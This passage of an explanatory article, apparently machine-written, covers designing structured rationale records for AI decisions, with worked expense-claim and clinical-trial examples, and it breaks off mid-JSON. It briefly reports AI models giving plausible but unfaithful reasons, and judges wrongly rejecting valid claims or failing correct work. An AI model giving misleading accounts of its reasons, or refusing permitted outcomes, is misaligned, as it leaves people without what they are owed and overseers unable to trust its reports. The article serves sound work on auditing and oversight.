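# Structured rationale records for AI outputs: criteria, evidence and uncertainty

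## What a rationale record is and who reads it

A rationale record is a structured statement of reasons attached to one output of an AI system. It sets out what the system decided, which criteria it applied, what evidence bears on each criterion and how uncertain each finding is. A criterion is one condition, taken from a policy, that someone can check separately for a case. A finding is the recorded result for that criterion: met, not met or unresolved. People and programs read these records, mainly to judge whether an output is plausible and whether it fits the policy.

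Giving reasons in a set form is older than AI. Courts have long judged public authorities' decisions on the grounds they gave at the time, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to send a "statement of reasons" to users whose content they restrict. In *Record Sufficiency*, an analysis of what a decision record must contain, Brandes (2026) calls this statement the most developed existing record of its kind. With AI, the system that makes the decision may also write the reasons.

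That system is often a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is usually a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. By predicting one token after another, it can write a decision and then a justification for it, but this process doesn't guarantee that the justification describes what led to the decision.

A record needs a fixed structure so that programs can read it. JSON, a common text format for this, stores data as names paired with values, such as `"quantity": 2`. People can read it without special tools, and nearly every programming language can process it.

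A schema defines which fields a record has, what type of value each one takes and which fields are required. With JSON Schema, a language for writing schemas, a designer can require, for example, that `quantity` be present and be a whole number of at least 1. A program can then reject any record that breaks the rule, but it checks only the record's form. Brandes reduced three invented records to the emptiest values that one published schema allowed, and they still passed, even though all 19 fields meant to carry answers were blank.

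### The four parts

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, propose ten requirements for systems in which AI modules, people and databases work together under a central control layer. The eighth is that every system action come with a structured rationale in four parts: the claim the system makes, the evidence it used, the level of uncertainty and the policy context. In their example, a hospital system flags a patient for possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinician gets more than an alert:

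- Claim: the patient is at elevated risk of sepsis.
- Evidence: rising heart and breathing rates, blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, and recent clinical notes that mention concern about infection.
- Uncertainty: a confidence of 0.87 "for this patient class", with a note that two signs support the claim while the immune markers conflict.
- Policy context: the screening rules that the patient's values triggered, and the version of the hospital's sepsis protocol in force (2.3).

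Without the policy context, the clinician could still see that the patient is ill, but not why the hospital raises an alert at this point. Without the version number, nobody could tell a year later which thresholds applied. The uncertainty entry mixes a figure for patients of this kind in general (0.87) with a reason for doubt about this patient (the conflicting immune markers). A clinician can follow up on the conflicting markers with another test.

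Kang and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment. They leave empirical validation to future case studies, so the paper gives no evidence that records with these four parts lead to better decisions. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for logging the reasoning of AI agents, is somewhat reassuring because it has much the same core: what the agent claimed, the evidence, the principles linking that evidence to the claim, what failed, what is missing, and the verdict.

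People disagree about how many outputs need a record. Kang and colleagues want one for every action. Brandes would keep records only for unsettled matters, where people disagree, the evidence is incomplete or a rule needs judgment, and would otherwise use an ordinary event log. The narrower scope takes less work and probably produces records that people read. But someone has to identify the unsettled cases beforehand, and a system that wrongly treated a case as routine would record no reasons for it.

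### Logs, reasoning traces, free text and model cards

A system log lists events in the order they happen. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log who confirmed a match and when, but not on what grounds. Brandes finds that organisations in general have the same gap, as they tend to keep the inputs and the outcome but lose the step between them.

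A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model produces on its way to an answer, and it looks like a ready-made rationale. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well this text shows which steps mattered. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, each checking for a possible mistake, but only one changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements would have allowed.

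The experiments used mostly small models and mathematics problems, so the numbers will not carry over to other settings. But *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also holds that traces do not always represent the computation behind an answer, and it asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether they do. Traces also have no fixed parts, so a model can skip a criterion without anyone noticing.

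Free-text explanations can hide omissions. A paragraph that covers three of four criteria can read as smoothly as one that covers all four, whereas a record with an entry for each criterion shows which one is missing. Free text may also come without anything to check it against. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) points out that when software labels security requirements as covered or not covered by an organisation's policies, a reviewer has little basis for verifying a label without the policy text behind it.

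Fixed fields don't solve the problem by themselves. Brandes examined 25 real statements of reasons from 25 online platforms. The official format has a field for why the content fell under the rule, but in 18 of the statements no free text gave that reason. One platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked, but that one entry is enough to show that a platform can fill in a required field without answering it.

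*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed documenting each model with a model card so that people choosing a model could compare candidates on performance and ethical grounds. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine categories, including intended use, training data, metrics and caveats, and notes a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. A card is the same for every case the model handles. It may include a warning that the model reads poor scans badly, but it can't show whether the model misread a particular person's receipt.

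### Plausibility, policy fit and faithfulness

A rationale record can be good or bad in three ways that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the stated reasons are to a reader who knows the subject. Policy fit is whether the decision follows from the policy, given the findings. Faithfulness is whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

Suppose a shop refunds shoes that come back unused within 30 days. A customer returns a pair on day 12, and a language model refuses the refund. Here are three records it might have written:

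- "The photograph shows worn soles, so the shoes are not unused." Anyone who sells shoes would accept this, and the refusal follows from it. But suppose the model would have paid out on the same photograph if the customer's message had been polite. Then the record is plausible and fits the policy, and it is unfaithful.
- "The customer has already returned six pairs this year." Suppose this really did tip the model. The reason is faithful, and many shopkeepers would sympathise, but the policy has no such condition.
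- "The box was open, so the shoes are not unused." Given that finding, refusal follows from the policy. No shoe seller would believe the finding.

The terms plausibility and faithfulness come from research on explaining models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. Their example is a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its output will tend to sound right but may not reflect how the model decided. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a reader's approval measures plausibility. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes a prediction of reoffending and its explanation at face value. Tests of faithfulness have to rely on indirect signs, and different tests can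 disagree, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats testing faithfulness as an open problem.

Faithfulness matters across cases, even if it hardly matters for a single decision that is right under the policy. The customer with worn soles was not owed a refund, whatever influenced the model. But the next customer, with equally worn soles and better manners, gets one, and a reader of the two records could not see why.

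Policy fit has a more recent basis in content moderation. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, call a decision defensible if a chain of reasoning leads to it from the content, the written rules and precedent, with no outside premises. Policy fit is a little narrower because it takes the findings as given. They used a language model to audit moderation decisions from Reddit, where both authors work, and the results show why agreement with a human decision is a poor substitute for policy fit. In one sample, a moderation model and the human label disagreed in 6,760 cases, and the audit found the model's decision defensible in 80.6 per cent of them. In about 6 per cent of decisions, the model and the label agreed on a decision that no rule supported. These figures depend on how well the auditing model reads rules, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

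### Who reads the record

Brandes says a record should let a reader do four things: explain why the decision came out as it did, see what it may and may not be relied on for, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Not every reader needs all four equally. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for AI output with visible evidence, assigns different questions to different groups of readers.

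The reviewer checks an output before or soon after it takes effect and decides whether to rely on it, challenge it or escalate it. The reviewer needs a record that makes the evidence for each finding quick to find and clearly marks whatever is unresolved, so that they can spend their time on those points.

The affected person needs the main reasons in plain words, with enough detail to dispute any one of them. In the EU this is partly a legal right. Under Article 86 of the AI Act (text from the AI Act Service Desk), people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must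 let people challenge the decision effectively. Many will hear the reasons from an employee who did not make the decision. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one such worker said in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI. So the record needs reasons that an employee can repeat to the affected person.

The auditor reads the record later and usually looks at many cases together. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In their hypothetical example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window,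 but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the claim, though the agent's log would not have revealed this.

An auditor can detect some problems from the record alone but not others, as two records that Brandes constructed show. The first presents a disputed labelling decision as unanimous. It passed every automatic check, and only a log from another source could expose the dispute. The second accurately records a wrong decision. A change was made before a clinical trial began, but the system applied the rule for changes made after the start. The automatic checks missed this too, but the record includes the dates, so a reader who applies the rule again will find the mistake.

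Downstream programs also read rationale records, though they are easily overlooked. *XABPs* (2025), a framework for explaining automated business processes, lists connected systems and AI agents beside people as recipients of explanations. A payment system has to find the decision in the same field every time, as one of a few permitted values, and it cannot interpret "mostly fine". Kang and colleagues describe what can go wrong without a fixed format. One hospital module recommends "Metformin 500" without a unit, and the pharmacy module interprets this as milligrams but records micrograms, an error a person might have noticed. A program's needs also conflict with those of the affected person, who gets little from a bare code, so a record that serves both needs fixed values and sentences.

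### An expense claim

Consider an invented case. An employee claims 540 euros for three hotel nights on a work trip. Of this sum, 18 euros carry the label "extras". The employer's policy has four criteria:

1. The trip had approval.
2. The room cost at most 170 euros a night, unless no cheaper room was available nearby.
3. The employee filed the claim within 30 days.
4. The claim includes no personal purchases.

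The trip had approval, and the employee filed the claim on day 25. The room cost 174 euros a night. The employee says the hotels were full but attaches no proof. The claim contains no explanation of the extras.

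## Turning a policy into criteria and a decision rule

The employer's four criteria don't specify when the 30 days start, whether "no cheaper room" means cheaper than the 174 euros on the bill or cheap enough to stay within 170, or what happens if a receipt is missing. If nobody settles these questions in advance, the model has to answer them again for every claim, and it may not answer them the same way each time.

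Answering them in advance takes five steps:

1. Split the policy into conditions that someone can answer one at a time.
2. Give each condition a type (yes or no, a number, a date) and a link to the policy passage behind it.
3. Write out every exception as a condition of its own.
4. State what happens when information is missing.
5. State the decision rule, meaning the way in which the findings combine into a decision.

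### Splitting the policy

A condition is small enough when it can fail in only one way. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a method for writing rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) with language models, calls a criterion atomic if it contains "exactly one independently fail-able requirement". "The room cost at most 170 euros and the receipt is attached" contains two, so if the finding is "not met", the employee can't tell whether supplying a receipt would help. When a criterion is split, the method also requires that the smaller criteria together cover the original's meaning and that each be necessary.

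The policy needs to be split into parts, and splitting the case instead can cause serious errors. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked language models whether an answer was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a reference text. When GPT-4.1 broke the answer into claims and checked each one, it identified only 16 per cent of the incomplete answers in one dataset as incomplete, because a list of what an answer contains doesn't show what it lacks. When it broke up the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, it identified 87 per cent of them. Someone who checked every statement in the expense claim (three nights, 174 euros, 18 euros of extras) could likewise confirm them all without noticing that an explanation is missing. Splitting the reference used 28 to 29 per cent more tokens on that dataset than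 asking for one overall judgment.

A criterion's source link and type help prevent changes of meaning. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks for AI agents, stores each criterion of an insurer's policy with its exact wording, the policy section and version it comes from, and the relevant facts from the patient's chart. A reviewer can then compare the criterion with the original sentence. The tasks have an average of 9.2 clinical criteria and as many as 50, so the expense policy is small by comparison. Classifying criterion 3 as a comparison of two dates means the designer has to name both, such as the last day of the trip and the day the claim arrived.

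Language models can do much of the splitting, though not reliably. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compared two ways of turning 372 written policies on data access into executable rules. A single prompt produced fully correct rules for 15.3 per cent of the policies. A pipeline that first split each policy did so for 50.3 per cent, and produced wrong rules or none for the rest. The pipeline also gave the model details of the data format and feedback from validation, so splitting accounts for only part of the improvement.

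Omissions seem to be the main danger. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) used a model to translate health insurance terms into rules. Of the wrong results, 73.5 per cent came from rules that lacked the right attribute, often because the model had missed it in a long list. In the other 26.5 per cent, the model had written too few rules. A designer can catch many such gaps by marking each sentence of the policy with the criteria drawn from it and then reading the unmarked sentences.

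A person who knows the policy should also approve the final list. In *RubricBench* (2026), people comparing pairs of AI answers chose correctly 92.0 per cent of the time with human-written criteria and 61.0 per cent with criteria from a Gemini model. Those criteria concerned the quality of answers, and a policy text gives a model more guidance, but the size of the gap is still a reason to have a person check the list.

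### Exceptions and missing information

Exceptions cause trouble because they nest, as when A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on such rules in *Confidently Wrong*. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. They reran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. All seven errors rejected an applicant who qualified. A prompt that told the model to check each exemption separately reduced these errors to four but added 20 wrong approvals. Simpson, Kozak and Doake develop a rule engine for such decisions, so they have an interest in the result, and most of the failures had gone by April. But however good the model is, a reader still needs to see which exceptions the system checked.

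Each exception therefore becomes a condition with its own finding. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance decisions, does this with waiting periods: whether the policy waives the period is a separate true-or-false judgment, which fixed rules then combine with the others. In the expense policy, criterion 2 becomes two conditions joined by "or":

- 2a: the room cost at most 170 euros a night.
- 2b: no room at 170 euros or less was available nearby.

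Missing information also needs a rule. The designer can let a gap count against the claimant, let it count in the claimant's favour, fill it with a stated default, or leave the finding unresolved. None of these options is neutral. For example, if gaps count against claimants, those with incomplete paperwork lose even if they meet the conditions.

It also helps to record why something is missing, because a doctor can supply a detail missing from a patient's notes but can't repair a failed model call. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. "Insufficient documentation" means that the notes lack a required detail, and "not evaluable" means that the system had no applicable rule or got no usable assessment from the model.

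Models notice gaps more often when they are told what information is required. Hölter and colleagues gave four models 14 billing items with missing details, with and without an explicit list of the details each item required. The models recognised 13, 5, 14 and 12 of the gaps with the list, and 7, 0, 11 and 11 without it. The policy should therefore state what counts as proof for condition 2b, for example a screenshot of a booking site from the day of booking.

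### Requiring every criterion, or adding up a score

The simplest decision rule is to approve if all criteria are met, refuse if any is not met, and otherwise refer the case to a person. Refusal comes before referral, so if the trip had no approval, nobody needs to ask about the extras. Hölter and colleagues use a similar order, in which a contradiction or rule violation outranks an assessment that failed, which outranks a missing detail.

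The main alternative is a weighted sum. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and a result vᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and the output passes if S reaches a threshold τ. This suits questions of quality, where strengths can make up for weaknesses. An essay with a weak ending may still be a good essay.

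Most policies don't permit such trades. Suppose each of the four expense criteria has a weight of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.7. A claim that includes a spa treatment but is otherwise in order scores 0.75 and passes, so filing promptly helps offset an expense that breaks the policy. A weighted sum also handles unresolved findings badly, because each one needs a number. Counting them as 0 treats missing proof as failure, and the total doesn't show that this happened. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an uncertain finding also moves the total as much as a certain one.

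When a claim must meet every criterion, one wrong finding is enough to stop a valid claim from being approved. Suppose a model judges each criterion correctly 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. With nine criteria, all nine findings are right in only 0.97⁹, or about 76 per cent, of cases, so nearly a quarter of fully valid claims would be refused or referred. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with essays in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every sub-criterion and better on at least one. Strict rules like this tended to lower agreement with people's overall scores.

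A policy can mix the approaches. CHI-Bench attaches an "all items" or "any item" rule to each criterion, following the insurer's logic. A grant programme might require proposals to meet every formal eligibility criterion, then rank the eligible ones by weighted score.

### Vague standards and disagreement between raters

If the policy had required a "reasonable" room price, the cleanest approach would be to ask the policy's owner for a number. A limit of 170 euros is easy to check, but it makes 174 euros a violation, even though few people would call 170 reasonable and 174 unreasonable. This is partly why limits come with exceptions.

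A criterion that can't be expressed as a number needs anchors. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists checklists, measurable thresholds, examples of what does and doesn't qualify, and explicit decision rules. Huynh and colleagues tested a combination of such edits on essay scoring. The models already judged each criterion separately, and the edits added context and three sample essays. GPT-4o's agreement with human scores for an essay's ideas rose from 0.474 to 0.552 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). A Llama model's agreement stayed at 0.552, and agreement on some other criteria fell slightly. Anchors are therefore worth trying, but the designer has to test them on the model that will apply them.

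Small qualifiers in a policy can change the verdict on a case. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) sets out two versions of one policy on sharing user data. The strict version treats sharing as unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version treats it as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise it, or significant harm. A case without any record of authorisation fails under the strict version but may pass under the lenient one. Some standards will stay vague whatever the designer does, and *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which translates policies into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or wrong rules. It is better to mark such a criterion as a matter of judgment and send it to a person than to invent precision the policy lacks.

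A designer can find out which criteria still need work by having two people apply them independently to the same cases, then calculating their agreement on each criterion. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague did this with 120 conversations between customers and an AI agent. They agreed in 84.2 per cent of cases on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in 65.0 per cent on whether it had complied with the policy, which was asked as a single question. They then met, narrowed the policy question to the final result and judged again, which raised agreement to 74.2 per cent.

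That improvement is smaller than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave their usual mix of answers at random. Kappa stayed at 0.306 because both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which raised expected agreement to about 63 per cent. Kappa on the task question was 0.686. Kappa drops when one answer dominates, so it is wise to read the disputed cases too. Im concludes that each clause of the policy should become a separate check on specific events in the conversation.

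Raters can disagree because a criterion is badly worded or because the question is hard. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a second rater disagreed with the rubric's designers partly over matters of interpretation, and partly because some criteria were underspecified and the designers had filled the gaps from their memory of workshops with the community. Designers need to write that remembered context into the criteria.

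Testing a criterion requires human raters. Using several language models instead would be cheaper, but the results so far are discouraging, because models can evidently settle on a reading that people don't share. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models apply rubrics, then had one of the five rewrite the criteria on which they disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the five then rose by 0.069 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance.

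### Deciding the expense claim

With the exception written out, the claim looks like this:

| Condition | What the claim contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trip had approval | An approval | Met |
| 2a. The room cost at most 170 euros a night | 174 euros a night | Not met |
| 2b. No room at 170 euros or less was available nearby | The employee's word, no proof | Unresolved |
| 2. Either 2a or 2b holds | | Unresolved |
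| 3. The employee filed within 30 days | Filed on day 25 | Met |
| 4. The claim includes no personal purchases | 18 euros of unexplained "extras" | Unresolved |

No criterion has failed, since 2b could still rescue criterion 2. But two are unresolved, so the rule refers the claim to a person.

A pivotal condition is a fact whose change would reverse the decision or, for a referral, settle it. This claim has two. Approval requires both proof that no room within the limit was available nearby and an explanation that the extras were work costs. If such a room was available, or if the extras were not work costs, the claim is refused. The employee could also settle criterion 4 by withdrawing the 18 euros. When the record lists these conditions, the reviewer knows what to ask and the employee knows what to send.

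The reviewer doesn't need to look at the approval or the filing date again. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of partial referral on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They predicted each paper's review score from a model's assessments of ten aspects plus human assessments of only some. With three well-chosen human assessments, the average error was within 0.013 points of the average error with all ten. The best aspects to refer were those where human judgments varied in ways that the model missed and that affected the score. A language model had extracted the "human" assessments from existing reviews, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

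Working through the case also exposes a flaw in the policy. If the extras turn out to be a film and a beer, the rule rejects all 540 euros because 18 of them are ineligible. Most employers would presumably deduct the 18 euros and pay the rest. If so, criterion 4 has to apply to each item, and the decision rule has to allow partial payment.

### VERDICT

VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, is the most complete attempt so far to derive decisions in this way. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presented it in September 2026. Language models read the texts, and a logic solver makes the decision.

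A language model first translates the trial's entry requirements into a logical formula. Its smallest parts are single conditions, each with a kind (a diagnosis, a lab value, a date), a set of allowed values and a link to the source text. A model then looks for each condition in the patient's record and gives it one of three statuses:

- Observed: the record settles the value, and the system keeps the supporting evidence.
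- Imputed: the record doesn't settle it, but a written policy supplies a default, and the system notes the basis for it.
- Unresolved: neither the record nor the policy supplies a value.

The solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which checks whether any assignment of values can make a set of logical and numerical conditions all true. VERDICT keeps the observed and imputed values fixed, and the solver searches for values for the unresolved ones. If some values satisfy all the requirements, the patient is eligible, and those values go into the record as assumptions. Otherwise the patient is ineligible.

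This makes VERDICT lenient when information is missing. It would approve the expense claim, listing the assumptions that no cheaper room was available and that the extras were work costs. That is reasonable for trial screening, where staff check the assumptions before anyone enrols, but it would be odd for a system that pays out money.

A second solver pass finds the pivotal conditions. For an ineligible patient, the solver keeps the trial's requirements fixed and looks for the smallest set of changes to the patient's values that would make the patient eligible. If a trial admits only stage IV cancer and the patient is at stage III, the solver returns the stage. For an eligible patient, it looks for the smallest set of changes that would break the requirements. Several sets may be equally small, and the solver returns only one, so a record should not present that set as the only way to change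 the decision. A language model then puts the result into sentences without changing the decision.

#### Accuracy and missing evidence

VERDICT's developers compared it with several language-model matchers that decide directly, using 552 patient-trial pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, VERDICT was right in 90.2 per cent of pairs and the best competitor in 87.9 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, VERDICT was right in 76.6 per cent and the best competitor in 69.9 per cent. A panel of five GPT-5 prompts supplied the reference answers, and a clinician checked a sample of 32.

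On a further 363 pairs with official human judgments, VERDICT reached 83.8 per cent with GPT-5-mini, 81.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69.7 with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another solver-based system scored 73, 70 and 56, so a solver alone doesn't explain VERDICT's advantage. These models are all older or smaller. On the 552 pairs, VERDICT's lead over direct matching was much smaller with GPT-4.1 than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so it might shrink further with current models.

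VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official judgment on 59 of the 363 pairs, and the developers traced the cause of each disagreement. The most common cause, in 31 pairs, was that the benchmark never states how to treat missing evidence. The system read the requirements correctly in these pairs but filled the gaps differently from the benchmark. In another 14, the benchmark's judgments were broader than strict eligibility. Only 10 disagreements came from mistakes in translating the requirements. Three involved practical requirements that no patient record could settle, and in one the trial's text was incomplete.

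#### Following the policy on gaps

Writing the rule down does not ensure that a language model will apply it correctly. The developers tested how often two direct matchers, each with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, reached the decision that the missing-data policy required. Without the policy, the matchers reached it in 63 to 70 per cent of cases. With the policy in the prompt, they reached it in 65 to 68 per cent, and one matcher did slightly worse. Even when the system applied the policy to each criterion and gave them the results, the matchers combined those results into the required decision in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases. VERDICT cannot combine findings wrongly, though the findings it starts from can still be wrong.

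#### Changing the pivotal conditions

One of several tests of faithfulness is to remove a matcher's stated reasons for rejecting a patient, which should reverse the decision if those reasons are the true ones. A language model edited each patient's record to remove the stated obstacles, a second model discarded faulty edits, and the matcher decided again. The direct matchers reversed their decision in 27 to 65 per cent of cases. TrialGPT, an earlier matcher that judges each criterion separately, did so in 61 per cent. Some of the failures may come from incomplete reasons rather than false ones, though the difference hardly matters to a patient who acts on the advice. For example, a patient with three obstacles stays ineligible if the matcher names only two and those are removed.

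Within its own logic, VERDICT always reverses its decision, because the solver computed the conditions for that purpose. When it read the edited records afresh, it reversed in 84.3 per cent of cases. That figure is uncertain, because a clinician examined 15 of the edits made for VERDICT and found only 7 valid. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 80.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 56 to 95, against 72.7 per cent (65 to 82) for the best direct matcher. VERDICT probably does better, but the size of the difference is unclear from this sample. The test also covered only rejections.

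#### What the clinician thought

One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two direct matchers, on 16 pairs for each matcher, without knowing which system had written which. VERDICT won 13 and tied 3 against the first matcher, and won 11, tied 2 and lost 3 against the second. In the first comparison, VERDICT averaged 5.00 out of 5 for making clear what to do next, and the matcher averaged 3.12. The blinding is important because the reviewing clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

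The ratings also call for caution because they measure plausibility, and a clear layout apparently makes a wrong decision seem more plausible too. In four of the 16 pairs in the first comparison, VERDICT was wrong and the other matcher was right. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in three of them and called the fourth a tie.

#### Where the guarantee ends

The solver's result is correct only for the formula it receives. In an audit of 348 translated criteria, a language model judged 94.3 per cent fully correct. The faults were mostly wrong nesting and mishandled negation. In at least 4 of 40 trials, the translation also dropped part of a range, so "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". The patient records in both test sets were synthetic, short and tidy. Real records contain contradictions and repetition, which would probably degrade the evidence step first.

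### Computing the decision or leaving it to the model

The main reason to compute the decision from the findings is consistency. The same findings always lead to the same decision, and that decision fits the policy to the extent that the rules reflect it. If the decision is wrong, the error is in a finding or a rule, so a reader knows where to look.

Programs can also check the rules themselves. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, automatic checks found every structural fault the researchers had planted. Language models reviewed sets of 64 rules that each included one that could never apply, and they noticed it in only 2 or 3 of 10 sets.

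Rules also stay fixed, whereas a model's performance can change without notice. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6 per cent on construction insurance cases in March 2026 and 100 per cent in April, with the same prompt and model name. Nobody had announced a change, and a firm that had tested the model in March would have had no warning if the score had fallen instead.

The drawback is that someone has to translate the policy into rules and redo part of that work whenever the policy changes. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) got strong results from tax law in logical form but calls the need for manual translation "a constraining assumption". Rules also can't account for circumstances their author didn't foresee, such as a storm that closed every cheap hotel in town after the employee had booked.

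Leaving the decision to the model avoids all this, and it can be more accurate. Hölter and colleagues tested both designs on 36 invented billing cases. In the computed version, rules checked codes and quantities, the model judged whether the notes supported each item, and a fixed order of precedence determined the outcome. In the other, the model received everything in one prompt and decided.

| Model | Correct, computed | Correct, model decides | Wrong approvals, computed | Wrong approvals, model decides |
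|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Two models did better when they made the decision directly than when it was computed from their judgments, one of them by a wide margin. The computed version was at a disadvantage because it accepted a judgment of support or contradiction only with an exact quotation from the notes, so it discarded some correct judgments that lacked one. However, the weakest model made far fewer wrong approvals with the computed version. Small differences mean little with 36 cases and a single run.

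A model that decides from the full policy text can also be too strict. When Im gave the policy document to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in that study, the model caught all 11 forbidden changes to customer data but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human raters considered entirely correct. Without the document, it missed 6 of the forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 conversations.

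For a policy like the employer's, with a few explicit conditions and many similar claims, it seems better to have the model assess only the individual criteria and to compute the decision from its findings. The case for this is weaker when most criteria call for judgment, because the rules then add little to the findings. If the budget allows another model call, a designer can also ask the model for a decision, then refer the claims where the two decisions differ. Some of these differences will come from model errors, and others from cases the policy's author didn't anticipate.

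## Choosing the fields

The expense claim now has a finding for each condition and a decision, which is to refer it to a person. These alone wouldn't make a usable record. An auditor who opens it next year also needs the version of the policy that applied, the employee needs to know what to send, and the payment system needs to know which claim to hold. Ten groups of fields cover these needs:

| Field | Question it answers | Type | Main readers |
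|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Which case and output is this, and from when? | Unique codes, timestamps | Programs, auditors |
| Versions | Which policy, model and schema applied? | Codes | Auditors |
| Decision | What did the system decide? | One of a few fixed codes | Everyone |
| Findings | Which criteria did the case meet? | List with one coded entry per criterion | Reviewers, affected people |
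| Evidence | What does each finding rest on? | List of evidence pointers | Reviewers, auditors |
| Uncertainty | Why might a finding be wrong? | Code and sentence, plus a number if someone has tested it | Reviewers |
| Assumptions | What did the system take as true without evidence? | List of sentences, possibly empty | Reviewers, auditors |
| Pivotal conditions | What would reverse or settle the decision? | Lists of criteria | Reviewers, affected people |
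| Alternatives | What ruled out the other decisions? | List | Reviewers, auditors |
| Human action | What did a person do with the output? | Empty until someone acts | Auditors, affected people |

Here is the record for the expense claim, with invented identifiers and dates:

```json
{
  "record_id": "R-2041",
  "case_id": "EXP-0713",
  "output_id": "EXP-0713-1",
  "decided_at": "2026-11-03T10:11:58Z",
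  "created_at": "2026-11-03T10:12:00Z",
  "versions": {"policy": "travel-4", "model": "assessor-7", "schema": "1.0"},
  "decision": "refer",
  "findings": [
    {"criterion": "1", "finding": "met", "evidence": ["E1"], "uncertainty": null},
    {"criterion": "2a", "finding": "not_met", "evidence": ["E2"], "uncertainty": null},
    {"criterion": "2b", "finding": "unresolved", "evidence": ["E3"],
     "uncertainty": {"code": "no_proof",
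       "note": "The employee says the hotels were full but attached no proof."}},
    {"criterion": "3", "finding": "met", "evidence": ["E4"], "uncertainty": null},
    {"criterion": "4", "finding": "unresolved", "evidence": ["E5"],
     "uncertainty": {"code": "no_explanation",
       "note": "Nothing explains the 18 euros of extras."}}
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "E1", "source": "approval-318", "at": "status"},
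    {"id": "E2", "source": "hotel-bill", "at": "line 1"},
    {"id": "E3", "source": "claim-form", "at": "comments"},
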